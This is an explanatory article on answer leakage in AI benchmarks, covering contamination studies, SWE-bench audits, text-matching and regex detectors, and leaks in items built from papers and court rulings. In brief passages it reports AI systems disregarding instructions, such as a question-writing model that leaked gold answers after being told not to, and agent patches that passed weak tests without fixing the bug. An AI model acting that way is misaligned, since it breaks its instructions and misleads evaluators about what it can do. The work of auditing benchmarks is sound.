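# Answer leakage in benchmark questions: how supporting context can reveal the correct answer and how to detect it

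## What answer leakage is and how it differs from contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do, often alongside human experts who take the same test. Many benchmarks also supply supporting material, such as a patient's case history to read before naming the disease, or the set-up of an experiment to read before predicting the result. Each *item* in such a benchmark consists of a question, its *context*, any answer options, and the *gold answer*, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Context means everything the test-taker receives to help with the question, including pages that a search tool fetches during the test.

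*Answer leakage* is information in an item that yields the gold answer without the reasoning or knowledge the item is meant to test. Whether a sentence leaks the answer therefore depends on what the item tests. In a reading test such as SQuAD, the passage states the answer and the test-taker has to find it. *Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset in which the test-taker has to infer the answer from passages that don't state it. In one example, the question is which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles. An ordinary reading passage would name Lionel Messi as the most decorated player, but the passage in this dataset mentions only a player from Argentina who played for Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards. Adding the name "Messi" to that passage would leak the answer, because the test-taker would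 no longer have to infer it.

Tests of predicting an experiment's result are stricter still, because the context must not contain the result at all. For one such benchmark, *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wanted set-ups precise enough to reason from "without simply revealing the answer".

Leakage matters because people read a benchmark score as evidence of an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses the standard term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score supports a claim about that ability. Leakage reduces construct validity through a fault long known in educational testing, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness" in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Stray clues let some people answer correctly without using the ability being tested, so their scores come out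 too high. Suppose a model can really predict 30 results in 100, and 20 items in a set of 100 leak. It gets the 20 leaking items right, plus 30% of the other 80, and scores 44%. A reader who takes that score as the model's ability will overestimate it by almost half.

### One item in four versions

The item below is a constructed example, and the trial in it never took place.

> Context: Researchers grew two groups of tomato seedlings for four weeks with the same light, soil and water. A fan blew on one group for two hours a day. The other group stood in still air. The researchers then measured the height of every plant.
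>
> Question: Compared with the seedlings in still air, were the fan-blown seedlings (a) taller, (b) about the same height or (c) shorter?
>
> Gold answer: (c) shorter.

To answer the question as intended, a test-taker has to know or work out that wind bends the stems and that plants bent repeatedly tend to grow thicker and shorter. They also have to prefer this explanation to others, such as the idea that fresh air is good for seedlings. Small edits to the question can let a test-taker reach the answer in other ways.

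| Version | Change to the item | How a test-taker can reach "shorter" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | By reasoning about what repeated bending does to a growing stem |
| Stated leakage | The context gains the sentence "At four weeks the fan-blown group was the shorter of the two." | By reading it |
| Implied leakage | The context gains the sentence "Every lamp hung 20 cm above the leaves, so by week four the lamps over the fan-blown group were the lower ones." | By comparing the heights of the lamps |
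| Wording cue | Option (c) becomes "shorter, though the difference varied from plant to plant" | By picking the option with the most detail |

*Stated leakage* includes paraphrase as well as copying, so "the fan-blown group had put on less height" would also count. *Implied leakage* is harder to notice. The sentence about the lamps looks like a note on method and never mentions how tall the plants grew, yet someone who knows nothing about plants can get the answer from it. A *wording cue* is a feature of how the question or options are phrased that points to the gold answer. It is usually weaker than the other two. A test-taker who always picks the most detailed option has a better than one-in-three chance of being right but will sometimes be wrong.

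Now suppose the context contains a different sentence: "Stems that bend repeatedly release ethylene, a hormone that slows the lengthening of cells." This makes the item easier, but whether it leaks the answer depends on what the item is meant to test. If the item is meant to test reasoning from a mechanism to a result, the sentence is legitimate evidence, because the test-taker still has to connect the fan to the bending, the bending to the hormone, and the hormone to the height. The background knowledge that experts wrote for SciPredict is of this kind, and it raised the accuracy of models by about 3 percentage points on average. But if the seedling item is meant to test knowledge of plant hormones, the same sentence is a leak, because it states the knowledge being tested.

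This problem also occurs in machine learning outside question answering. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a study that predicted which patients had high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether they took medication for it. That input makes the prediction trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan divide other kinds of leakage into subtypes but not this one, because whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge. Messick also thought the question of what counts as irrelevant was "tricky and contentious".

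A reviewer can't decide whether an item leaks without knowing what it is meant to test, and some developers never state this. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a definition of what they were meant to measure, and that close to half of those definitions were contested. For the roughly one-fifth without a definition, a reviewer who suspects a leak must first guess the benchmark's purpose.

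### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a model sees test items or their answers during training. It inflates scores as answer leakage does, and writers often call both "leakage", but contamination comes from a particular model's training, not from the text of the item.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) shows contamination in an extreme form. The researchers tested four base models, which are language models that have been through only the first, general phase of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, switched off the signals that normally end an answer, and let the model keep writing. Some models answered the question and then went on to write other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a test item as recited only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or passage, and the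 gold answer, and none of it had been in the input.

By that strict count, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1% and zero. In one HumanEval problem, ERNIE reproduced a misprint, "examble" for "example", which programming skill alone would not explain.

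The count can overstate contamination or miss it. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. Qin and colleagues discount those matches because a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having memorized it. A count of zero shows only that this probe found no matches.

To measure how much recited items raised the scores, the researchers marked all of those items wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. The model may have been able to solve some of those items without memorising them, so 68.55 is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate. The new ranking also doesn't show that contamination usually reorders leaderboards. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*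 (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing models' performance on an item's original wording and on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. The two results are compatible because one very heavily contaminated model among four can change rank even if most leaderboards would keep their order.

The paraphrase comparison also shows how contamination differs from leakage. A model that has memorised an item does better on the original wording than on the paraphrase. But if a paraphrase of the seedling item keeps the lamps, it still reveals the answer to every model and person who reads it, just as the original does.

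Keeping a test secret does not help with leakage either. Suppose someone wrote the seedling item this morning and showed it to nobody. No model can have trained on it, and the sentence about the lamps still gives the answer away. Secrecy is not even a full cure for contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a private test set closes only one of the five routes they distinguish, the one by which the items themselves get into the training data. If the author of a new item took it from a published report, a model may have trained on the report. (One of their five routes, answers that a model finds while the test is running, counts as leakage in the terms used here, because pages fetched during the test belong to the context.)

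Answer leakage does not depend on how well known a benchmark is. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real bug reports on open-source software. In one of their tests, a model reads a report and has to name the files that programmers changed to fix the bug. The researchers paired 199 of the benchmark's reports with similar reports from the same projects that had never been in the benchmark. The path or name of a correct file appeared word for word in 63 of the benchmark reports (31.7%) and in 57 of the others (28.6%). The likeliest explanation is that people who report a bug often mention the file where they ran into it, so a file-finding test built from such a report contains the leak too.

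Careful authors can also introduce leaks into their own benchmarks. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compares how well different kinds of error messages help AI agents whose requests to a piece of software have failed. Its authors found that the messages in their control condition already contained the answer, so the comparison meant little. They fixed the messages and only later discovered that the task prompts leaked as well. They attribute this to the same people having written both the task descriptions and the program that checks the answers, so that both reflected their idea of what was correct.

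### What the test-taker already knows

A botanist may answer the clean seedling item at once because she knows what wind does to young plants, and a model may do the same if it learned that general fact from textbooks. Both are using the knowledge the item tests. A model that has read a report of this very trial can instead recall the result without predicting anything. Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction, treating prior access as contamination when it lets a system achieve the score by some means other than the capability the score is supposed to measure.

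Even legitimately acquired general knowledge spoils a test of whether a model uses the context, and several papers call this leakage too. *LastingBench* (2025) uses "knowledge leakage" for correct answers that come from training data instead of the supplied text. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) uses the phrase in much the same sense, and reports that three models could answer between 31% and 78% of the questions in existing benchmarks with no context. This is a defect in a test of retrieval, even though the wording of the questions may not give away the answers.

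Mozafari and colleagues filter for answer leakage and contamination separately. They discard a question if any word in its hints means the same as the gold answer. They then give the remaining questions to six language models without hints, and the final test includes only questions that none of the six can answer. But they blur the two terms when they move 5,000 of the questions that models could answer without hints into the training set, arguing that "answer leakage" matters less there. Those questions had already passed the filter for hints that leak the answer.

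*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) distinguishes answer leakage from contamination. Language models in the study judge which variables in a network cause which others, and peer reviewers worried that the models might be drawing on something other than causal reasoning. An auditor read everything the models received and scored how easily a reader could recognise the benchmark and, separately, how much of the causal structure the text gave away. A context can do badly on one score and well on the other. For example, famous variable names may identify a network without revealing any causal links, while a helpful description of an obscure variable may reveal several.

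### Precision and recall

Most methods for finding leaks produce a list of suspect items. The list will include some sound items and miss some leaking ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that leak, and *recall* is the share of leaking items that the method flags.

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 200 items leak, and a detector flags 25 items, 15 of which are among those 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Deleting all the flagged items would remove 10 sound ones and leave 5 leaking ones among the remaining 175. Those 5 are *residual leakage*, and the leak rate would fall from 10% to about 3%.

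Precision also depends on how common leaks are. The detector in this example wrongly flags 10 of 180 sound items. With the same error rates, on a set of 200 items in which 100 leak, it would flag 75 leaking items and 5 or 6 sound ones, for a precision of about 93%. Researchers often check their tools on samples to which they have deliberately added many bad items, so the precision they measure may overstate the tool's precision on an ordinary benchmark.

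*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks multiple-choice benchmarks separately for three faults: items that appear online (contamination), options that make the answer guessable without the question, and writing errors. For the contamination check, a language model reads search results and decides whether the item appears in them. Against human labels on 229 items, this check had a precision of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.68, which implies a recall of about 0.56. When it flags an item, it is usually right, but it misses more than two in five of the items that human annotators found online. Balepur and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the search service, which returned only some of the pages that the annotators could find by hand. Their sample also had a higher share of flawed items than a random draw would, because they chose items partly by whether the tool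 had flagged them.

Recall takes more work to measure than precision. Checking the flagged items is enough to estimate precision, but to estimate recall someone also has to look for leaks in the items that the method passed as clean.

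## Contexts and questions that state the answer, and text matching to find them

Stated leakage usually occurs because whoever wrote the text already knew the answer. Sometimes the writer didn't know the text would become part of a test. For example, a programmer reporting a bug may have found the faulty line and pasted a correction into the report. In other cases, a language model is shown the gold answer when it writes the question and includes part of that answer in the question.

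### Bug reports that contain the fix

Software repair is the main case. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, consists of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. The gold answer is the *patch*, or set of code changes, that the project's developers made, but any patch that passes the project's tests counts as correct. If the report contains the developers' fix, a model can pass by copying it.

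Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, looked for such cases among the successes of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model open files, edit them and run commands. SWE-agent running on GPT-4 led the SWE-bench leaderboard when the study began. The published results marked 286 tasks as solved, and the researchers could confirm from the logs that every test had passed for 251 of them. For each of these 251 tasks, three of the researchers independently read the report and compared SWE-agent's patch with the developers' patch, then settled disagreements by discussion.

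In 82 cases (32.67%), the report or the comments under it outlined the solution. One report to SymPy, a mathematics library, contained the exact code the project needed. In another 78 cases (31.08%), the patch was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but passed because the tests were too weak. The researchers accepted the remaining 91 patches as correct. They counted fixes in the comments because, by their account, the models received the comments too. A fix that appears only in the comments would not leak in a set-up that withholds them.

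They then examined two smaller versions of the benchmark. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks and is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which human annotators had screened for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. The table gives the counts for all three sets, and its "leaks removed" column is calculated from them.

| Set | Tasks passed | Fix in report or comments | Weak tests | Solve rate | Leaks removed | Weak tests removed too |
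|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 251 of 2,294 | 82 | 78 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Lite | 54 of 300 | 18 | 8 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| Verified | 112 of 500 | 37 | 25 | 22.4% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Leakage is one of two faults behind the fall from the first solve rate to the last. On Verified, leaks account for 7.4 of the 12.4 points. On the full set, Aleithan and colleagues report a steeper fall, from 12.47% to 3.97%, but the 12.47% includes the 35 tasks whose logs did not confirm a pass. The "leaks removed" column probably overcorrects, since it treats every leaking task as a failure and GPT-4 might have fixed some of those bugs without help.

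The 18 and the 37 appear to cover only leaking reports among the tasks that SWE-agent passed, so they would leave out any among the tasks it failed. Aleithan and colleagues describe reviewing every report in Lite and Verified, but they express the counts as shares of the passed tasks (18 of 54 and 37 of 112).

### Grading every report

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, did grade every report in Lite, whether or not a model had solved the task. Their main subject was a simple repair system of the same name, which finds the faulty code, writes candidate patches and tests them in a fixed order. To learn which tasks it could solve, they sorted the 300 reports by how much of the solution each one contained:

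- no solution;
- a partial solution, such as some of the steps;
- every step of the solution, described in words (9.7%, or 29 reports);
- the exact patch (4.3%, or 13 reports);
- a proposed solution that differs from what the developers did (5.0%, or 15 reports).

By this count, 42 of the 300 reports state the fix in full, more than two-thirds of them in words. The misleading reports show that a proposed fix is not necessarily a leak, so someone has to compare it with the gold answer.

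Combining the two audits gives a rough estimate of how much the leaks helped. If both teams identified the same reports, SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 18 of the 42 leaking tasks (43%) and 36 of the other 258 (14%). Nobody has checked that the labels agree, and bugs that come with a suggested fix may be easier in other ways. But Xia and colleagues also found that all the systems they compared did better on reports that described the solution steps.

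Xia and colleagues built a cleaner set of 249 tasks by dropping reports that contained the exact patch, were misleading or lacked necessary information. The score for SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 18.0% to 16.9%, while the score for Agentless rose from 32.0% to 33.7%. The results were mixed because the filter removed some nearly impossible tasks as well as some easy ones. They had no rule for dropping the 29 reports that describe the whole fix in words, so most or all of those probably remain.

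Whether those 29 are residual leakage depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Real bug reports often include suggestions, and programmers should use the good ones, so the suggestions belong in a test of how many real reports a system can handle. But people usually cite these scores as evidence that a model can diagnose a fault and devise a repair, and the suggestions supply most of the diagnosis and repair.

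### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

Both audits are now out of date, since they concern models that solved between a tenth and a half of the tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center moved its public dashboard to a harder benchmark as models neared the maximum score on older ones. A model that solves nearly every task gains little from a leak, so the solve rates from 2024 can't be used to correct a score from 2026.

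OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The Decoder reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

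These are mostly complaints about contamination and bad tests. The leaks that Aleithan and colleagues found are a separate fault, and 37 of them were in Verified, which developers had manually vetted for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, not for leaks. Some later accounts still treat the problem as solved. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) cites the 2024 audit and then says that Verified addressed the problem through this vetting.

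In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. By then the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

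### Questions written with the answer in view

A language model that writes questions can leak answers much more often than people who report bugs do. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026) measured this in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*. They wanted questions that would help a model find all the facts of particular kinds in a medical text, such as every adverse drug reaction in a case report.

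To get such questions, they gave GPT-OSS-120B the document, the kind of fact to look for and the gold answers. The model wrote a set of questions, and a second run of the model tried to answer them from the document. The model could then revise the questions based on what those answers had missed, for up to five rounds. They instructed it to leave anything related to the gold answers out of the revised questions.

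It often included them anyway. Before any filtering, at least one round produced a leaking question for 44.6% to 64.6% of the samples, depending on the dataset. Each sample pairs one document with one kind of fact. Across all four datasets, this happened for 993 of 1,850 samples (54%). The researchers' example of a leak is "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" when that reading is a gold answer.

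Sharif and colleagues describe these as questions that contain a gold answer verbatim, but their count also includes near-verbatim wording and specific doses or measurements, which they told the language model doing the check to flag. The same model rewrote the questions it flagged. The researchers then read 600 question sets that had been through this process and found 5 that still leaked. This 0.83% is the rate of residual leakage, though they call it a false negative rate. Many of the 600 sets had no leak to miss, so the share of leaks that got through must be higher.

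The filtered questions may still help models in ways the leakage check did not cover. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions without access to the gold answers, models that used them averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 46.1. When it had the answers, and the questions went through several rounds of revision and the leakage check, the average was 80.3. Sharif and colleagues attribute the gain to better-aimed questions, and point out that small models trained on them also wrote better questions for new documents, where no gold answers were available. This is good evidence that models learn something general from the questions, but some of the 34-point gain could still have come from implied leakage, for instance from a question about skin symptoms that exists only because the gold answer is a rash.

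### How a text matcher works

The simplest way to find stated leakage is to search each item for its own gold answer. This search needs no language model, gives the same result every time, and takes seconds for thousands of items.

The program first *normalises* the gold answer and the context, which means putting them into a common form. This usually has lower case, single spaces and one style of hyphen and quotation mark. Too much normalising can erase differences in meaning. Deleting all punctuation turns 7.2 into 72, and reducing every word to its dictionary form turns "shorter" into "short", which then matches "a short interval".

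Next the developer lists *aliases*, other ways of writing the same answer. A drug may have a generic name and a brand name, such as paroxetine and Paxil. For the seedling item from the previous section, where the gold answer is "shorter", the developer might add "less tall" and "smaller".

The program then searches the context and the question for each of these strings. It has to skip the answer options, because they include the correct answer and would make every multiple-choice item match. It should also match whole words only, so that "no" does not match "snow".

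Exact search fails if a long answer appears with a word or two changed. For long answers, developers therefore measure *n-gram overlap*, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. If G_n(A) is the set of n-grams in the gold answer and G_n(C) the set in the context, then

overlap = |G_n(A) ∩ G_n(C)| / |G_n(A)|

A program can compute the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the context and flag the item if that share exceeds a threshold the developer chooses.

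Suppose the seedling item asked for a written answer, and the gold answer was "fan-blown seedlings were shorter than seedlings in still air". With the hyphen treated as a space, this has ten words and nine 2-grams. The clean context already contains two of them, "in still" and "still air", so the overlap is 22%. The leaking sentence "At four weeks the fan-blown group was the shorter of the two" adds only "fan blown", which raises the overlap to 33%. A harmless sentence saying that the researchers watered the fan-blown group in the mornings would raise it by the same amount. Because the overlap mostly reflects the shared subject, no threshold can separate these two sentences.

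A larger n gives fewer false alarms but misses more leaks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, checked 234,000 training questions that they had generated from scientific papers for contamination. They searched for 13-grams, or runs of 13 words, that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, and found none. A match that long is strong evidence of copying because it rarely happens by chance. But an answer of fewer than 13 words can never produce one, and many gold answers are far shorter. In three of the four medical datasets that Sharif and colleagues used, gold answers average between 1.7 and 3.0 words.

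Numbers need a separate comparison, because a string search for 0.25 would miss 25% and "a quarter". The program converts every number to a standard form and unit, then checks whether any of them equals the gold answer within a small tolerance. If the gold answer is 7.2 g/dL, it might accept anything from 7.15 to 7.25 g/dL, and it should recognise 72 g/L as the same concentration.

Text matching still misses answers that a reader can calculate from numbers in the context. If the gold answer is "20% shorter" and the context gives average heights of 30 cm and 24 cm, no number in the context equals 20%. The program could try subtracting and dividing every pair of numbers, but in a context with many measurements, some pair will give about 20% by chance.

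### Rules that look for an announced answer

A matcher can be more selective if it looks for phrases that people and models use to announce an answer. These phrases can be written as *regular expressions*, or regexes, which are search patterns with variable parts. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used four regexes to study *reasoning traces*, the working that some models write out before they answer.

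The researchers gave a weaker model the opening part of a stronger model's trace and tested whether it could finish the problem. If the opening part already stated the answer, the weaker model could simply copy it. The trace is the context here, and the researchers needed to know where in it the answer first appeared. For a set of competition mathematics problems, they searched for the gold answer in these positions:

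| Where the gold answer appears | Example | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box that marks a final answer in mathematical typesetting | "Final Answer:" and a boxed 119 | 46.8% |
| After "therefore" | "Therefore, the remainder is 4." | 27.2% |
| After "answer is", "answer should be" or "answer must be" | "So, the answer should be 104." | 15.3% |
| Anywhere, provided it is not part of a longer word or number | "plus 1 makes 8281." | 10.7% |

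They checked the rules against 100 hand-labelled sentences, 29 of which committed to an answer. Precision was 0.92 and recall 0.74, so the rules were usually right when they flagged a sentence but missed about a quarter of the stated answers. A regex built around one spelling of the answer will miss an equivalent one, such as 0.5 for 1/2, which may explain some of the misses. Consistent with that recall, the rules found the answer in only 83.9% of almost 50,000 traces that had led to a correct answer, although some of the other traces may not have stated it.

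Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces ranked first of twelve for how much they helped the weaker models on the mathematics problems, but fell to sixth when Roytburg and colleagues gave no credit for openings that contained the answer. Most other models moved by no more than two places.

On its two multiple-choice tests, where the gold answer is a letter from A to D, the team used a language model instead of regexes to judge whether each sentence settled on an option. Finding the right letter proves little, because a trace may mention every option while weighing them.

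A developer who reports running a leakage filter may not have checked for answer leakage, because some of these filters look for references to a missing source document instead. Li and colleagues ran what they call a source-leakage filter on the SPARK questions before the contamination check. Its 21 case-insensitive patterns match phrases such as "the paper", "the authors", "according to the provided" and "the text states", which suggest that a question depends on a document the test-taker will not have. The filter does not use the gold answer. It would discard "In the study, which seedlings were shorter?", which does not reveal the answer, and keep "Why did the wind make the seedlings shorter?" even if the gold answer is "shorter".

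### The matcher on the seedling item

For the seedling item, an exact matcher searches for "shorter", "less tall" and "smaller" in everything except the answer options.

| Sentence added to the context | Does it leak? | Match |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| "At four weeks the fan-blown group was the shorter of the two." | Yes, in the answer's own word | "shorter" |
| "At four weeks the fan-blown group had put on less height." | Yes, in paraphrase | None |
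| "Every lamp hung 20 cm above the leaves, so by week four the lamps over the fan-blown group were the lower ones." | Yes, by implication | None |

The developer could fix the miss in the third row by adding "less height" to the aliases, but the matcher would still miss "had grown more slowly" and "did not reach the top of the stake". If the developer added a broader word such as "lower", the matcher would flag the sentence about the lamps, but only by luck, and it would also flag a harmless remark about the lower leaves.

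Text matching can flag a context that doesn't reveal the answer. Suppose the question is "By how many centimetres did the average heights differ?" and the gold answer is "2". If the context says that the researchers grew two groups of seedlings and that the fan blew for two hours a day, a matcher that treats "two" and "2" as equal finds the answer twice, though neither phrase is about height. Requiring the unit, so that only "2 cm" or its equivalent counts, removes both false alarms.

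Yes-or-no answers have no unit to add. If the question is whether the fan affected the plants' height and the gold answer is "yes", the sentence in the second row gives the answer away without containing the word "yes". If the gold answer is "no", a remark that the plants received no fertiliser will produce a false match. Exact matching therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the context leaks a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to read the item.

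Text matching works best when the gold answer is long or distinctive, like a line of code or an unusual name, but it can only find answers that roughly keep their original form. In SWE-bench Lite, a program that compared code perfectly would flag the 13 reports that contain the exact patch and miss the 29 that explain the whole fix in words, so its recall would be 31%, though its precision might be excellent. Word-similarity scores can pick up some of the paraphrases that exact matching misses.

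## Items built from documents written after the answer was known

Benchmark developers often take their questions from documents whose authors already knew the outcome. A scientist writes up an experiment after it ends, and a judge explains a ruling after reaching it. When a developer splits such a document into a context and a gold answer, the context may include information that nobody had until the outcome was known, such as a measured value in a description of the method. Even if the developer removes all such information, the context may still hint at the answer, because the author knew the outcome when choosing which earlier facts to mention.

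In the seedling trial from the first section, a researcher could have written beforehand that every lamp would hang 20 cm above the leaves, but not that the lamps over the fan-blown group ended up lower. A developer who keeps only what people knew before the trial would cut the second detail. Suppose the report also mentions that the researchers had tested the soil for a fungus that stunts growth. The developer would keep this, because the researchers knew it before the trial. But they would have had little reason to report the test unless some plants had come out short, so a careful reader could guess that some did.

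The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) uses the term *feature leakage* for inputs that nobody had at the time of the decision. It recommends reconstructing exactly what a forecaster could have known on a given date, using the original version of any figure later revised. This method would catch the leak in the lamps example but not the one in the fungus example.

### Published experiments

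Sehwag and colleagues built the 405 items of SciPredict from papers in biology (half of the items), physics and chemistry (a quarter each). They accepted only papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025, so that the models they tested would not have trained on the results. The date limit does not prevent leakage through the context, because researchers writing a new paper also know their result.

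For each paper, experts in the subject filled in the same fields:

- the scientific field and subfield;
- the experimental set-up;
- the measurements the researchers took;
- a question about the outcome (40% are multiple-choice, 32% free-form and 28% numerical);
- the gold answer, which for a numerical question is a range;
- background knowledge, such as general principles and earlier findings, that would help someone make the prediction.

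A model receives the set-up, the measurements, the question and, in some runs, the background knowledge. It doesn't receive the paper's title, which would sometimes be enough to answer the question. One item asks how two species of capuchin monkey compare in social tolerance and problem-solving. The source paper's title states that brown capuchins are ahead of white-faced capuchins on both, which is the gold answer.

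Some set-ups also contain results. One item describes an apparatus that produces a beam of cold atoms, and asks how the beam's temperature and flux change when the researchers raise the power of the trapping lasers. The set-up mentions a typical light shift of -0.51 Hz, which looks like one of the experiment's own measurements. The item doesn't leak because the question isn't about the light shift, but if the expert had asked about that, the set-up would have stated the answer.

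An initial screen removed items that directly stated the answer in the set-up, were ambiguous, or came from simulations. Two rounds of expert reviewers then checked that each remaining item had a set-up precise enough to reason from, background that was necessary and sufficient, a clear and properly sourced gold answer, and the right difficulty. For multiple-choice items, they also checked that the wrong options were plausible. Items with problems went back for revision, and the team dropped those it could not fix. The whole process took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

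The list of things reviewers looked for doesn't include implied leakage, although someone judging an item's difficulty might notice it. Sehwag and colleagues also don't report how many items the screen removed for stating the answer, so they give no estimate of how often experts let the answer into a set-up or how many such items the screen missed.

The scores provide some indirect evidence. The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with web search switched off. They also recruited a separate group of experts and matched them to items in their own subfields. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the models and for the experts. In the "filtered" condition, the researchers quizzed each model on the background facts, then supplied only those it missed.

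| Test-taker | No background | Filtered background | Full background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.27 | 24.44 | 27.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.05 | 25.93 | 27.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.55 | 23.21 | 26.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.58 | 19.51 | 22.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.04 | 18.27 | 22.88 |
| Human experts | 20.25 | Not tested | 20.99 |

Adding the full background raised scores by about 3 points on average, and by 1.2 to 5.8 points for individual models. This limits how often the background can state the answer outright, because a model that can read the answer will get nearly all of those items right. For a model that scores 20% without the background, stated answers in about 4% of the items, or 15 of the 405, would be enough to produce a 3-point gain. More items could contain stated answers only if the background made models do worse on other items.

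The results from the filtered condition support the same conclusion. A model should not have learned a result from a paper that appeared after its training, so a leaked result would normally stay in the filtered background. Yet the filtered background raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by less than a point and slightly lowered the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. For most models, much of the gain from background seems to have come from restating facts they had already learned. Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception, since most of its gain came from facts it had not learned.

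The experts' gain is weaker evidence because it is small, from 82 correct answers to 85, and because the same person answered each item first without the background and then with it. Some may have kept their first answer. In the one example that Sehwag and colleagues print in full, an expert in particle physics gives the same answer and reasoning both times.

None of this tests the set-up or the question, which were present in every condition, so a leak there would raise scores both with and without background. But if the best model gets only 25% right, the answer can't be stated outright in more than about a quarter of the items, and some of its correct answers must be lucky guesses. Implied leaks that didn't help these models could be more common, though, and might help a stronger model.

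Remaining leaks are probably among the items that the experts found easiest to predict. Each expert rated how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the items they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Many of the items rated most feasible must follow from well-established principles, but items that leak would tend to get the same rating, so a reviewer with limited time could start there.

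The choice of background findings can also leak the answer, as the capuchin item illustrates. Its background describes the group of species that includes brown capuchins as notably tolerant of close neighbours, with many foraging traditions, including tool use, and white-faced capuchins as less known for using tools. Only one of the four options puts the white-faced monkeys lowest on both tolerance and problem-solving, so a reader who knows nothing about monkeys can choose it. These findings come from earlier studies and were available to a scientist planning the experiment, so they are fair evidence for a prediction. But the expert who selected them had read the result and may have left out, as unhelpful, any earlier study that pointed the other way. No check on dates would reveal such an omission.

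### Abstracts without their conclusions

PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) turns medical abstracts into yes, no or maybe questions. Each question comes from the paper's title, and its context is the abstract without the conclusion, which the developers held back because it answers the question.

The context in a PubMedQA item includes the study's results. If someone made the seedling trial into an item, the question might be "Does wind reduce the growth of tomato seedlings?", and the context would give the average heights of the two groups, perhaps 24 cm and 30 cm, with a measure of statistical significance. The test-taker has to interpret these numbers to answer the question. They are legitimate evidence in a test of interpreting results, but they would leak the answer if a developer reused the item to test predicting results, as SciPredict does. Nearly every other item made this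 way would have the same problem.

Cutting the conclusion from an abstract also works only if the authors drew no conclusions elsewhere in it. Many authors interpret their figures as they report them. If the results section includes "fan-blown seedlings were significantly shorter", the test-taker has little left to infer, even though the developer has removed everything under the heading "Conclusion".

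### Court judgments

In research on predicting court decisions, a model commonly predicts the ruling from the facts of the case. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes a standard version, in which the model predicts which articles of law the court found violated. The paper calls the facts the only input known before the court handles the case, but it also explains that they are the judges' own description of what happened between the parties. Although the events came before the ruling, the judges wrote the description as part of the judgment.

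Suppose a tenant contests an eviction. A judge who rules for the tenant because the landlord gave too little notice will record the exact date of the notice and may say little about the unpaid rent. A judge who rules for the landlord is likely to list the unpaid rent month by month. Both accounts can be accurate without mentioning the ruling, but a model trained on thousands of judgments can learn which details go with which result. A lawyer who wants a prediction before the hearing has no such account to give the model.

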